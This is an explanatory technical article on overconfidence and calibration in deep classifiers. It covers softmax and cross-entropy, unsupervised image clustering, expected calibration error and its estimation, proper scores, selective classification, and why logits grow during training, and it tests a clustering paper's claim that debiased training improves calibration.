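# Overconfidence in deep classifiers and whether debiased training corrects it

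## Classifier outputs, training losses and clustering without labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as photographs into "cat", "dog" or "truck", or tissue scans into "benign" or "malignant". Deep classifiers use a neural network with many layers, and they return a probability for every category along with their choice. People act on these probabilities, for instance when a clinic sends only the doubtful scans to a specialist. The probability given to the chosen category is often too high. A network may report values near 1 for its choices but be wrong far more often than those values imply, which researchers call overconfidence. A network is well calibrated when the probabilities it reports match the share of its predictions that are correct.

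One proposed remedy for overconfidence comes from work on clustering, where a network groups images without labels. In *I-Con*, Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025) mix a uniform distribution into the target that the network learns to match. They call this debiasing and report that it improves both calibration and clustering accuracy.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class. These numbers are the logits, which the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) defines as the model's outputs before normalisation. A logit can be negative or larger than 1, and the logits for one image need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. For a logit $z_c$ belonging to class $c$,

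$$q_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and truck computes the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network predicts "cat", and its maximum predicted probability, also called its confidence, is 0.665.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential grows by the same factor and the factor cancels. Stretching the differences does change the probabilities. The logits 10, 5 and 0 rank the classes in the same order as before, so the prediction is still "cat", but the probabilities become 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. An output like this, with one entry so close to 1 that the others are nearly 0, is called saturated.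 Saturation is a matter of degree, because no finite logits give a probability of exactly 1.

### Losses and gradients

To train a network one needs a number, the loss, for how far its output lies from the output one wanted. For a photograph with the label "cat" the wanted output, or target, is the distribution (1, 0, 0), which practitioners call one-hot. The usual loss is the cross-entropy between the target $p$ and the output $q$:

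$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c.$$

With a one-hot target, every term but one drops out, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. In natural logarithms, the output from the logits 2, 1 and 0 has a loss of 0.41 if the photograph shows a cat, 1.41 if it shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a truck. The saturated output is more confident that the photograph shows a cat, so its loss is slightly lower if that is right (0.007) but much higher if the photograph shows a dog (5.01) or a truck (10.01).

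A target need not be one-hot. It could be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and then even a perfect match leaves a cross-entropy of 0.64, which is the target's own entropy $H(p)$, a measure of how spread out it is. Subtracting that amount gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c} = H(p,q) - H(p).$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Against the target (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the divergence is 0.07 for the output (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and 0.87 for the saturated output. Most of the 0.87 comes from the truck class, to which the target assigns 0.1 and the saturated output almost nothing. The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions. Putting the output first and the target second gives 0.20 for the same saturated case. The general loss in *I-Con* puts the target first. When the target is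 fixed, minimising the cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the divergence, as Alshammari and colleagues point out in one of their proofs, because the two differ only by $H(p)$, which the network cannot influence.

Training changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which there may be millions. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training loop in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) computes the gradient of the average loss over a small batch of examples, multiplies it by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. It then repeats these steps with the next batch. Because each step goes against the gradient, the loss tends to fall.

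The gradient reaches the weights by way of the logits, and at the logits it has a very simple form. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) derives it line by line. When the logit $z_n$ rises, the probability of its own class changes at the rate $q_n(1-q_n)$, and the probability of any other class $i$ changes at the rate $-q_i q_n$. Put these rates into the derivative of the cross-entropy, and nearly everything cancels:

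$$\frac{\partial H(p,q)}{\partial z_n} = q_n - p_n.$$

The gradient at the logits is the output minus the target. The paper states this for one-hot targets, but it also holds for softer targets, because the cancellation only requires the target's entries to add up to 1.

For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0 and the label "cat", the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). A step in the opposite direction raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. If a step of size 1 could be applied directly to the logits, they would become 2.335, 0.755 and −0.090, and the probability of "cat" would rise from 0.665 to 0.773. In a real network, the step changes weights that all images share, so the logits of any one image generally don't change by exactly these amounts. Researchers call a gradient "vanishing" when its entries become so small that the steps hardly change the weights.

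### Grouping images without labels

Without labels, there is no target such as (1, 0, 0) to compare an output with. A network can still end in a softmax over $C$ clusters, which gives each image a cluster assignment, a list of $C$ probabilities that add up to 1. The training signal then has to come from positive pairs, meaning two images that should be in the same cluster, although no one has specified which cluster.

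The easiest way to obtain such a pair is to alter a copy of an image. Ji, Vedaldi and Henriques (2018), in *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation*, rotate, flip or rescale an image or change its colours, on the assumption that a flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat. They use probabilities over clusters rather than a hard choice of one cluster because the softmax is differentiable, so the gradient can pass through it.

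Agreement within pairs is not enough to train on, however. A network that puts every image into cluster 1 achieves perfect agreement and has learned nothing. Ji and colleagues avoid this by maximising the mutual information between the two assignments $z$ and $z'$ of a pair, which is the amount that knowing one of them reveals about the other:

$$I(z,z') = H(z) - H(z\,|\,z').$$

The first term is large when the images are spread evenly over the clusters, and the second is small when one assignment determines the other. If every image is in cluster 1, both terms are zero and so is the mutual information. With three clusters, the maximum mutual information is $\ln 3$, about 1.10. A network reaches it only when the clusters are equal in size and every assignment is one-hot and the same for the two members of a pair, up to a renaming of clusters.

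Training on altered copies of the same image teaches a network to ignore rotation and colour, but it never pairs photographs of two different cats in different rooms. *SCAN* (Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues, 2020) therefore pairs different photographs. It first trains a network on a task that needs no labels, such as recognising altered copies of one image as the same image. This network produces a feature vector for each photograph, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for photographs with similar content. SCAN then pairs every photograph with its 20 nearest neighbours in this feature space and trains the clustering network to give both members of a pair the same assignment.

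Their loss contains the logarithm of the dot product of the two assignments, which is computed by multiplying the two probabilities for each cluster and summing the results. The dot product reaches its maximum of 1 only if both assignments give the same cluster a probability of 1. Two photographs with the same assignment of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) have a dot product of only 0.51. A second term spreads the images over the clusters so that they do not all end up in one.

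On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Van Gansbeke and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 56.3% with altered copies alone to 79.3% with five neighbours per image. A photograph's neighbour sometimes shows a different kind of object. When the researchers used the true labels to remove these false positives, accuracy on CIFAR-10 came close to that of a fully supervised network.

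They also use the maximum predicted probability during training. After the clustering stage, they treat every assignment with a confidence above 0.99 as a label and continue training with ordinary cross-entropy, which raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.8% to 87.6%. This step relies on their observation that very confident assignments tend to be correct.

In *Exploring the Limits of Deep Image Clustering using Pretrained Models*, Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) drop the first stage and take their features from large pretrained vision models. They measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors and train only a small three-layer network on top. They found that altered copies did not improve results further in this setting, so they could compute all the features once, in advance.

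*I-Con* uses a modified version of their protocol for its main experiments. Alshammari and colleagues train a single linear layer on features from DINO, a family of vision models trained without labels. Every training batch contains two altered copies and two nearest neighbours of each image. The loss is a Kullback-Leibler divergence between a fixed distribution, which marks the images that count as neighbours, and the distribution implied by the cluster assignments.

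### Hungarian accuracy

A clustering network numbers its clusters arbitrarily. Training does not tie cluster 1 to cats, for example, so we must decide which class each cluster stands for before counting correct answers. Suppose a network sorts 100 photographs each of cats, dogs and trucks as follows.

| | Cats | Dogs | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 10 | 80 | 5 |
| Cluster 2 | 85 | 15 | 5 |
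| Cluster 3 | 5 | 5 | 90 |

Reading the clusters in order as cat, dog and truck would make 115 of the 300 photographs correct, or 38%. Matching cluster 1 with dogs and cluster 2 with cats makes 255 correct, or 85%, and none of the other possible matchings does better. That 85% is the Hungarian accuracy. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) gives the general recipe. Let $C_{jk}$ be the number of images in cluster $j$ with true class $k$, find the one-to-one matching $\pi^\star$ with the largest total

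$$\sum_j C_{j,\pi(j)},$$

and report that total as a share of all images. Three clusters allow only six matchings, which one could check by hand. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the collection of over a million photographs on which *I-Con* reports its main results, the number of matchings is astronomical, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

The matching uses the true labels, even though the method is presented as needing none. Ji and colleagues argue that this step involves no learning and only makes the score independent of how the network numbered its clusters. The number of clusters is a more substantial piece of outside knowledge, and Van Gansbeke and colleagues and Adaloglou and colleagues both set it to the true number of classes in their main comparisons.

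Under the one-to-one rule, only one cluster can take the label "cat". If a network separates indoor cats from outdoor cats, every cat in one of the two clusters counts as an error, even if the split is sensible. Some of the error on ImageNet is similar. Van Gansbeke and colleagues found that misplaced images tended to land in a cluster from the same broad group, such as one breed of dog in another breed's cluster, and they doubt that ImageNet has a single correct grouping. Adaloglou and colleagues reached 61.6% accuracy on ImageNet with the best self-supervised features.

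Hungarian accuracy depends only on which cluster has the largest probability for each image, so raising that probability from 0.665 to 0.993 does not change the score.

### The claim about debiasing

The fullest statement in *I-Con* that debiasing improves calibration is in the caption of a figure with two histograms of maximum predicted probabilities, one for a network without debiasing and one for a network with a debiasing weight of 0.4 (the share of the uniform distribution in the mixture). Alshammari and colleagues describe the first network as overconfident and poorly calibrated and the second as better calibrated. They write that debiased training makes optimisation less stiff "by reducing the prevalence of saturated logits, mitigating vanishing gradient issues". (Strictly, the softmax output saturates, since logits have no upper limit.) The caption contains three separate claims.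 The claim that fewer outputs saturate concerns only the probabilities and can be checked without labels. Better calibration concerns the relation between those probabilities and how often the predictions are right, while the claim about vanishing gradients concerns whether the weights still receive a usable signal during training.

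## What calibration means and how it is measured

Checking whether debiasing improves calibration requires labels, and a single labeled prediction is not enough. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and the photograph shows a dog, the 0.8 may still have been reasonable, because a well-calibrated network is wrong on one in five such predictions. Measuring calibration therefore means collecting many predictions with similar probabilities and counting how many are right. Meteorologists were suggesting this for weather forecasts by the early 1900s, as Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) recount in *T-Cal*.

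### The top prediction, each class, or the whole vector

A classifier with ten classes reports ten probabilities per image, and researchers disagree about how many of them calibration should cover. The usual choice is to look only at the largest. Write $\hat y$ for the class with the largest probability, $\hat q$ for that probability (the confidence) and $Y$ for the true class. The top prediction is calibrated if, for every value $s$ of the confidence,

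$$P(Y=\hat y \mid \hat q = s) = s.$$

If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes this as by far the most common notion of calibration for problems with several classes. For a clustering network, a prediction is right if Hungarian matching assigns the predicted cluster to the true class.

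It ignores every probability except the largest. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, imagine a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The patient has good reason to care about the 10%. Calibration of each class separately requires, for every class $c$ and every value $s$,

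$$P(Y=c \mid q_c = s) = s.$$

*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) argues for looking beyond the top class, using the example of a classifier with the classes "no creature", "person" and "animal". The classifier outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every image, while 60% of the images show no creature, 10% a person and 30% an animal. Its top prediction is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts "no creature" with confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. But the class "person" is miscalibrated, because its probability is three times too high.

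The strictest requirement applies to the whole vector $q$ at once. For every vector $v$ that the network can output, and every class $c$,

$$P(Y=c \mid q = v) = v_c.$$

A network can meet both weaker conditions and still fail this one. In the example below, it produces four different outputs, each for a quarter of the images.

| Output (no creature, person, animal) | Actual shares among those images |
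|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |

The probability of "no creature" is exact in every row, and it is always the largest, so the top prediction is calibrated. The class "person" is calibrated too. Its probability is 0.2 in the first two rows, where people appear in 30% and 10% of the images, an average of 20%. Its probability is 0.3 in the last two rows, where people appear in 20% and 40% of the images, an average of 30%. The errors for "animal" cancel in the same way. But the full output (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) implies that people and animals are equally likely, when people are three times as common among those images.

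### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|P(Y=\hat y \mid \hat q) - \hat q|\,\big].$$

Nobody can compute this directly from a test set, because a network rarely reports exactly the same confidence twice. If only one image has the confidence 0.8317, the accuracy at 0.8317 comes out as 0 or 1. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence. With $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions in bin $b$, the estimate is

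$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b|,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of correct predictions in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ their mean confidence.

For example, a classifier might make ten predictions with confidences 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. The two least confident predictions are correct, as are one of the next three and three of the top five. Grouping the predictions into confidence bins of width 0.2 gives the following results.

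| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.110 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.175 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.385.

These bins have equal width. Equal-mass bins instead hold equal numbers of predictions. Splitting the same ten predictions into two bins of five gives a mean confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.60 in the lower bin, and 0.95 and 0.60 in the upper bin. The ECE is now 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.185, less than half the previous value, although the predictions are unchanged. The lower bin now contains two underconfident predictions and three overconfident ones, and their errors nearly cancel.

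For deep classifiers, the placement of bins matters most near a confidence of 1. Lee and colleagues describe fixed settings such as 15 equal-width bins as standard. The highest of these bins runs from 0.933 to 1, so if most outputs are saturated, most predictions fall in it, and 0.94 and 0.9999 are treated as much the same confidence. Some of the lower bins may be almost empty, which makes their accuracy hard to estimate, as *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) points out. Equal-mass bins divide the crowded region more finely, but their edges can be so close together that they cause numerical problems.

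A reliability diagram plots the same quantities, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Perfectly calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, and overconfident bins lie below it. The three equal-width bins above would appear at (0.50, 1.00), (0.70, 0.33) and (0.95, 0.60). The diagram shows the direction of each error, which the ECE discards by taking absolute values. However, it usually does not show how many predictions a bin contains, so a bin of four images looks as reliable as a bin of four thousand. Lee and colleagues omit bins with fewer than ten images from their diagrams because noise dominates in them.

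### What a histogram of confidences leaves open

A histogram of maximum predicted probabilities, the kind of evidence that *I-Con* offers, shows the counts $n_b$ but not the accuracies. If two models each give half of their predictions a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, their histograms are identical, but their calibration can be very different.

| | Accuracy at confidence 0.9 | Accuracy at confidence 0.6 | Overall accuracy | ECE |
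|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 0 |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | 75% | 0.3 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, while Model B is 0.3 too high on half of its predictions and 0.3 too low on the other half. Both have the same histogram and the same overall accuracy, so a reader cannot tell them apart from these alone.

The two together do set a limit in one direction. Let $\bar c$ be the mean confidence, which one can calculate from the histogram, and $a$ the overall accuracy. Each is the average of the bin values with weights $n_b/n$. Hence

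$$|\bar c - a| = \Big|\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b)\Big| \le \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}|\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b| = \widehat{\mathrm{ECE}},$$

because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The two sides are equal when the model errs in the same direction in every bin. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general result, that grouping predictions into bins can only lower the calibration error, and putting everything into a single bin gives the bound above.

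A network with a mean confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.62 therefore has an ECE of at least 0.35. If the mean confidence falls to 0.62 while the accuracy stays at 0.62, the lower bound falls to 0, but the ECE does not necessarily fall. Models A and B both have a lower bound of 0.

The ECE also has an upper limit. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a bin can be underconfident by at most $1-\mathrm{conf}_b$, and it follows that the ECE is at most $2-\bar c-a$. For the network with a mean confidence of 0.97, this limit is 0.41, so its ECE must lie between 0.35 and 0.41. When mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.62, the limit is 0.76, which is too loose to be useful. A histogram and an accuracy figure can therefore be enough to show that a network with saturated outputs is overconfident, but not that a network with moderate confidences is calibrated.

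### Two errors in the estimate

An ECE computed from a labelled test set is only an estimate, and it is subject to two errors that work in opposite directions. One is cancellation within bins, which makes the estimate too low. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any choice of bins, there is a case where the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their construction, the model is overconfident on half of each bin and underconfident on the other half.

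They also measured how much this matters in practice, using VGG-16, an image network that classified 64.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They first recalibrated it by fitting a function on 20,000 labelled images to improve its confidences, then measured the remaining calibration error on 25,000 other images. With 15 bins the error seemed to be about 0.02, but when they used finer bins they found that it was at least twice as large.

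Using more bins makes the other error worse, because each bin then holds fewer predictions. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions with confidence 0.8 and they form one bin, eight are right on average, but in any one sample it may be seven, nine or even all ten. The ECE uses absolute values, so deviations in either direction increase it, and the expected gap in this bin is 0.097 even though the true gap is 0. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, it would be 0.010. Statisticians call this systematic excess the bias of an estimator, which is unrelated to the debiasing in *I-Con*. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a version of the ECE with squared gaps, that the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions.

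For squared gaps there is also a correction, which meteorologists devised and Kumar and colleagues analysed:

$$\widehat{E}^2 = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

The subtracted term estimates how large the squared gap would be from chance alone. If seven of the ten predictions at confidence 0.8 are right, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is 0.7 × 0.3 / 9 = 0.023, which leaves −0.013. The estimate can be negative even though a true squared error cannot, and over many samples from a calibrated model the positive and negative values average to 0. These values also offset each other across bins. Kumar and colleagues show that, as a result, the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to it as for the uncorrected estimate.

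They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network. Of 10,000 validation images, they used 3,000 to recalibrate each of the ten classes separately and to round the outputs to 10 or 100 values (bins) per class. They treated the calibration error on the remaining 7,000 images as the truth, although it is itself an estimate from a larger sample. They then drew small samples from the 7,000, calculated both estimates on each, and repeated this 1,000 times. The corrected estimate came closer to the truth, most clearly with 100 bins or few images. With 10 bins the result was less clear, although the correction avoided the largest errors.

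The ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, has no such simple formula. Kumar and colleagues propose simulating new accuracies for each bin from a normal distribution, measuring how much the ECE rises on average, and subtracting that rise from the original estimate. This worked well in their experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but they call it a heuristic and have no proof that it works in general.

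Both errors get much worse for calibration of the whole vector. In the binning scheme that Lee and colleagues use for their theory, cutting each dimension into five parts gives $5^9$ bins for ten classes, almost two million. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a classification algorithm on the network's outputs. To estimate an average absolute gap, this algorithm only has to determine whether each probability is too high or too low. The estimate is unbiased if the algorithm gets every direction right, and each mistake adds bias in proportion to the size of the gap.

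### Testing for miscalibration

Even a perfectly calibrated network has a positive ECE on a finite test set, so a test of calibration has to account for the error that chance can produce. *T-Cal* tests the hypothesis that the network is perfectly calibrated, using a corrected estimate of the squared calibration error similar to the one above. Lee and colleagues generate artificial outcomes from the network's own confidences, so that a prediction with confidence 0.8 counts as right with probability 0.8 and the network is calibrated by construction. They repeat this 3,000 times and set the threshold at the estimate that only 5% of the repetitions exceed. The test runs with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and rejects calibration if the real estimate exceeds the threshold for any of these bin counts.

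The correction is essential. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the uncorrected estimate is, on average, no larger for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one.

Lee and colleagues applied the test to the top predictions of nine image networks, three each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Before recalibration, the networks had ECEs between 2.02% and 15.2%, and the test rejected calibration for all nine. On CIFAR-10, they then recalibrated with isotonic regression, which fits a function from confidence to accuracy that never decreases, and measured the result on 8,000 images. The test still rejected calibration for a ResNet-50 network with an ECE of 0.62%, but not for a VGG-19 network with an ECE of 1.13%. Small differences in ECE between two networks are therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated. The test result also does not establish that the VGG-19 network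 is calibrated, only that 8,000 images did not provide significant evidence against it.

Lee and colleagues prove that if the gap between accuracy and confidence can switch sign arbitrarily fast as the confidence changes, no amount of data suffices to detect it reliably, so one has to assume some smoothness. For $K$ classes and a smoothness parameter $s$, the smallest calibration error that $n$ samples can reveal is of the order $n^{-2s/(4s+K-1)}$. If $s=1$, the gap changes at a bounded rate. If one tests the whole vector of predicted probabilities, detecting an error half as large then takes about 6 times as many images with two classes and about 90 times as many with ten. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues test only the top prediction, which reduces the problem to two outcomes, right and wrong.

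### Proper scores

Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. On a collection that is half cats and half dogs, a model that outputs 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated, as Kumar and colleagues note, but it cannot tell cats from dogs. Proper scores measure calibration and usefulness together. A score is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected result. Suppose an image shows a cat with probability 0.7, and the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for a cat, 0 otherwise). The average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. With absolute differences, the average penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, so absolute difference is not proper because it rewards overconfidence.

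The average squared penalty is the Brier score. Log loss, the cross-entropy with the true label from the previous section, is also proper. Both split into two parts. Consider all predictions with confidence $q$, and let $c$ be the share of them that are right. Their average squared penalty is

$$c(1-q)^2 + (1-c)q^2 = (q-c)^2 + c(1-c).$$

The term $(q-c)^2$ is the squared calibration error. The other term does not contain $q$, so changing the reported number cannot reduce it. It is small when $c$ is near 0 or 1, that is, when the model sorts its predictions into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, call the averages of these two terms calibration loss and refinement loss.

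For log loss the split has the same form as the identity between cross-entropy, divergence and entropy in the previous section. If $C$ is the vector of actual class shares among the images with output $q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C\,\|\,q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(C)\big].$$

The divergence measures miscalibration of the whole vector, and the entropy measures how mixed the groups are. Every proper score splits this way, a result that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits to Bröcker (2009).

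Models A and B have the same refinement loss. Each has one group that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time, which gives (0.09 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.165. Model A has no calibration loss, so its Brier score is 0.165. Model B has a calibration loss of 0.3² = 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.255. With right and wrong as the two outcomes, the log loss is 0.50 for Model A and 0.77 for Model B. Both scores distinguish the two models even though their histograms are identical, and neither score needs bins, because each is an average penalty over the test images. But each score combines calibration and refinement, so if a new training method lowers the log loss, the network may be better calibrated, or it may only have learned to distinguish the classes better. Calculating the calibration loss separately brings back the problem of estimating accuracy at each confidence.

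Mimori and colleagues further split refinement loss into the randomness of the labels themselves, which no model can remove, and what they call grouping loss. For example, a model may assign a confidence of 0.6 to a group of images and classify 60% of them correctly, but be right on 90% of the easy images and only 30% of the hard ones. Its confidence is calibrated for the group as a whole, but too low for the easy images and too high for the hard ones.

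### Calibration and ranking

The clinic that sends doubtful scans to a specialist uses confidence in another way. It needs the network's mistakes to have lower confidence than its correct answers, and the actual numbers matter much less. This is selective classification, in which a model answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

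$$\mathrm{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong answers with } \hat q \ge \tau}{\text{all answers with } \hat q \ge \tau}.$$

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the confidences rank the predictions well. Plotting risk against coverage for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) summarises how well the confidences rank the predictions across all thresholds, and lower values are better.

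Two more models show the difference between ranking and calibration. Model C also has 75% accuracy but reports a confidence of 0.75 for every prediction. Model D is model A with inflated confidence, 0.99 instead of 0.9 and 0.95 instead of 0.6. In the table, ties in confidence are broken at random.

| | Confidences | ECE | Brier score | Risk at 50% coverage | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.165 | 10% | 0.146 |
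| Model B | 0.9 and 0.6, accuracies swapped | 0.30 | 0.255 | 40% | 0.354 |
| Model C | 0.75 throughout | 0 | 0.188 | 25% | 0.250 |
| Model D | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.230 | 10% | 0.146 |

Model D is badly overconfident, but it is as useful as model A for choosing which scans the clinic should pass on, because its inflated probabilities rank the scans in the same order. Model C is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help with that choice. Anyone who relies on the probabilities themselves, for example to decide whether the chance of disease justifies an operation, would prefer model C's calibration to model D's.

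Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) make the same separation in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. They find that training on softened labels, which may improve calibration, consistently worsens the ranking. They call predictions overconfident when they are likely to be wrong but have high confidence compared with the other predictions, and by that definition model D is not overconfident.

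The best possible curve depends on the classifier's accuracy, so a high AURC may come from many errors or from poor ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) proposes isolating the ranking by training other models to predict the classifier's loss on each input. If none does much better than the loss estimate computed from the classifier's own probabilities, the classifier's ranking is already close to ideal at every level of coverage. If one does much better, its predictions identify the inputs the classifier ranked wrongly.

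## Why supervised classifiers produce saturated outputs

A network trained on one-hot labels can lower its loss on a correctly classified image by becoming more confident, as long as its confidence is below 1. This almost directly explains why outputs saturate on the training images, but overconfidence on new images needs further explanation.

### Larger logits lower the loss

Take an image with true class $y$ and multiply all its logits by a positive number $s$. The order of the logits stays the same, and so does the prediction. How the loss $L$ changes with $s$ follows from the gradient at the logits, which is the output minus the target:

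$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \sum_c (q_c - p_c)\,z_c = \sum_c q_c z_c - z_y.$$

Here $q$ is the output at scale $s$, so the last sum is an average of the logits weighted by the output probabilities. If the true class has the largest logit, this average is below $z_y$, because the softmax gives every other class a positive probability. The derivative is then negative at every $s$, so multiplying the logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss. For the photograph of a cat with logits 2, 1 and 0, doubling the logits lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14.

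A training set is separable if the network can classify every image in it correctly. Once the network does so, multiplying the weights and offsets of its last layer by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss on every image. The loss approaches 0 as that number grows, but no finite weights bring it to 0, so there is no minimum at which the logits would stop growing.

Probabilities react strongly to modest logits. The table below assumes ten classes, with the predicted class leading nine equal rivals.

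| Lead | Confidence | Loss if the prediction is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 1.46 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.059 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 10.00 |

Increasing the lead from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by 0.058 on each correct prediction and raises it by 4.94 on each wrong one, so it reduces the average loss only if fewer than about 1.2% of predictions are wrong.

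Errors on the training images limit how far apart the logits grow. Suppose a network with two classes has the same gap between its larger and smaller logit on every image, and classifies 90% of the images correctly. The average loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The best gap rises to 4.6 at 99% accuracy and 6.9 at 99.9%. At 100%, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no best value. In this example, minimising cross-entropy makes confidence match accuracy on the training images, rather than accuracy on new ones.

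### How fast the logits grow

The absence of a finite minimum does not by itself prove that training sends the logits towards infinity. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear classifiers with two classes. Let $w$ be the weight vector, and flip the sign of the inputs $x_n$ in one class so that a correct classification always means $w^\top x_n > 0$. Separable data have some vector $w_*$ that gets every example right. For a loss $\ell$ that always decreases as the score $w^\top x_n$ grows,

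$$w_*^\top \nabla L(w) = \sum_n \ell'(w^\top x_n)\; w_*^\top x_n < 0,$$

because every $\ell'$ is negative and every $w_*^\top x_n$ is positive. The gradient is therefore not zero at any finite $w$. Gradient descent with small enough steps does drive the gradient towards zero, and it can only do so if the weights grow without limit.

They also worked out the speed. After $t$ steps the weights are

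$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ points in the direction that leaves the widest margin between the two classes, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than the first term. One can see where the logarithm comes from by following a single lead $m$. When $m$ is large, the gradient is close to $e^{-m}$, so $m$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-m}$, and the solution is roughly $m = \log t$. Going from a lead of 5 to a lead of 10 then takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5 did. How saturated a network becomes depends on how long it trains.

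Soudry and colleagues prove the same logarithmic growth for softmax classifiers with more than two classes, on almost all separable datasets. According to the literature review in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), later researchers extended the two-class result to stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches. They also found that Adam, a variant with adaptive step sizes, favours a different kind of margin. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mainly lengthening the weight vector while its direction changes slowly. The proof covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the rest stays fixed.

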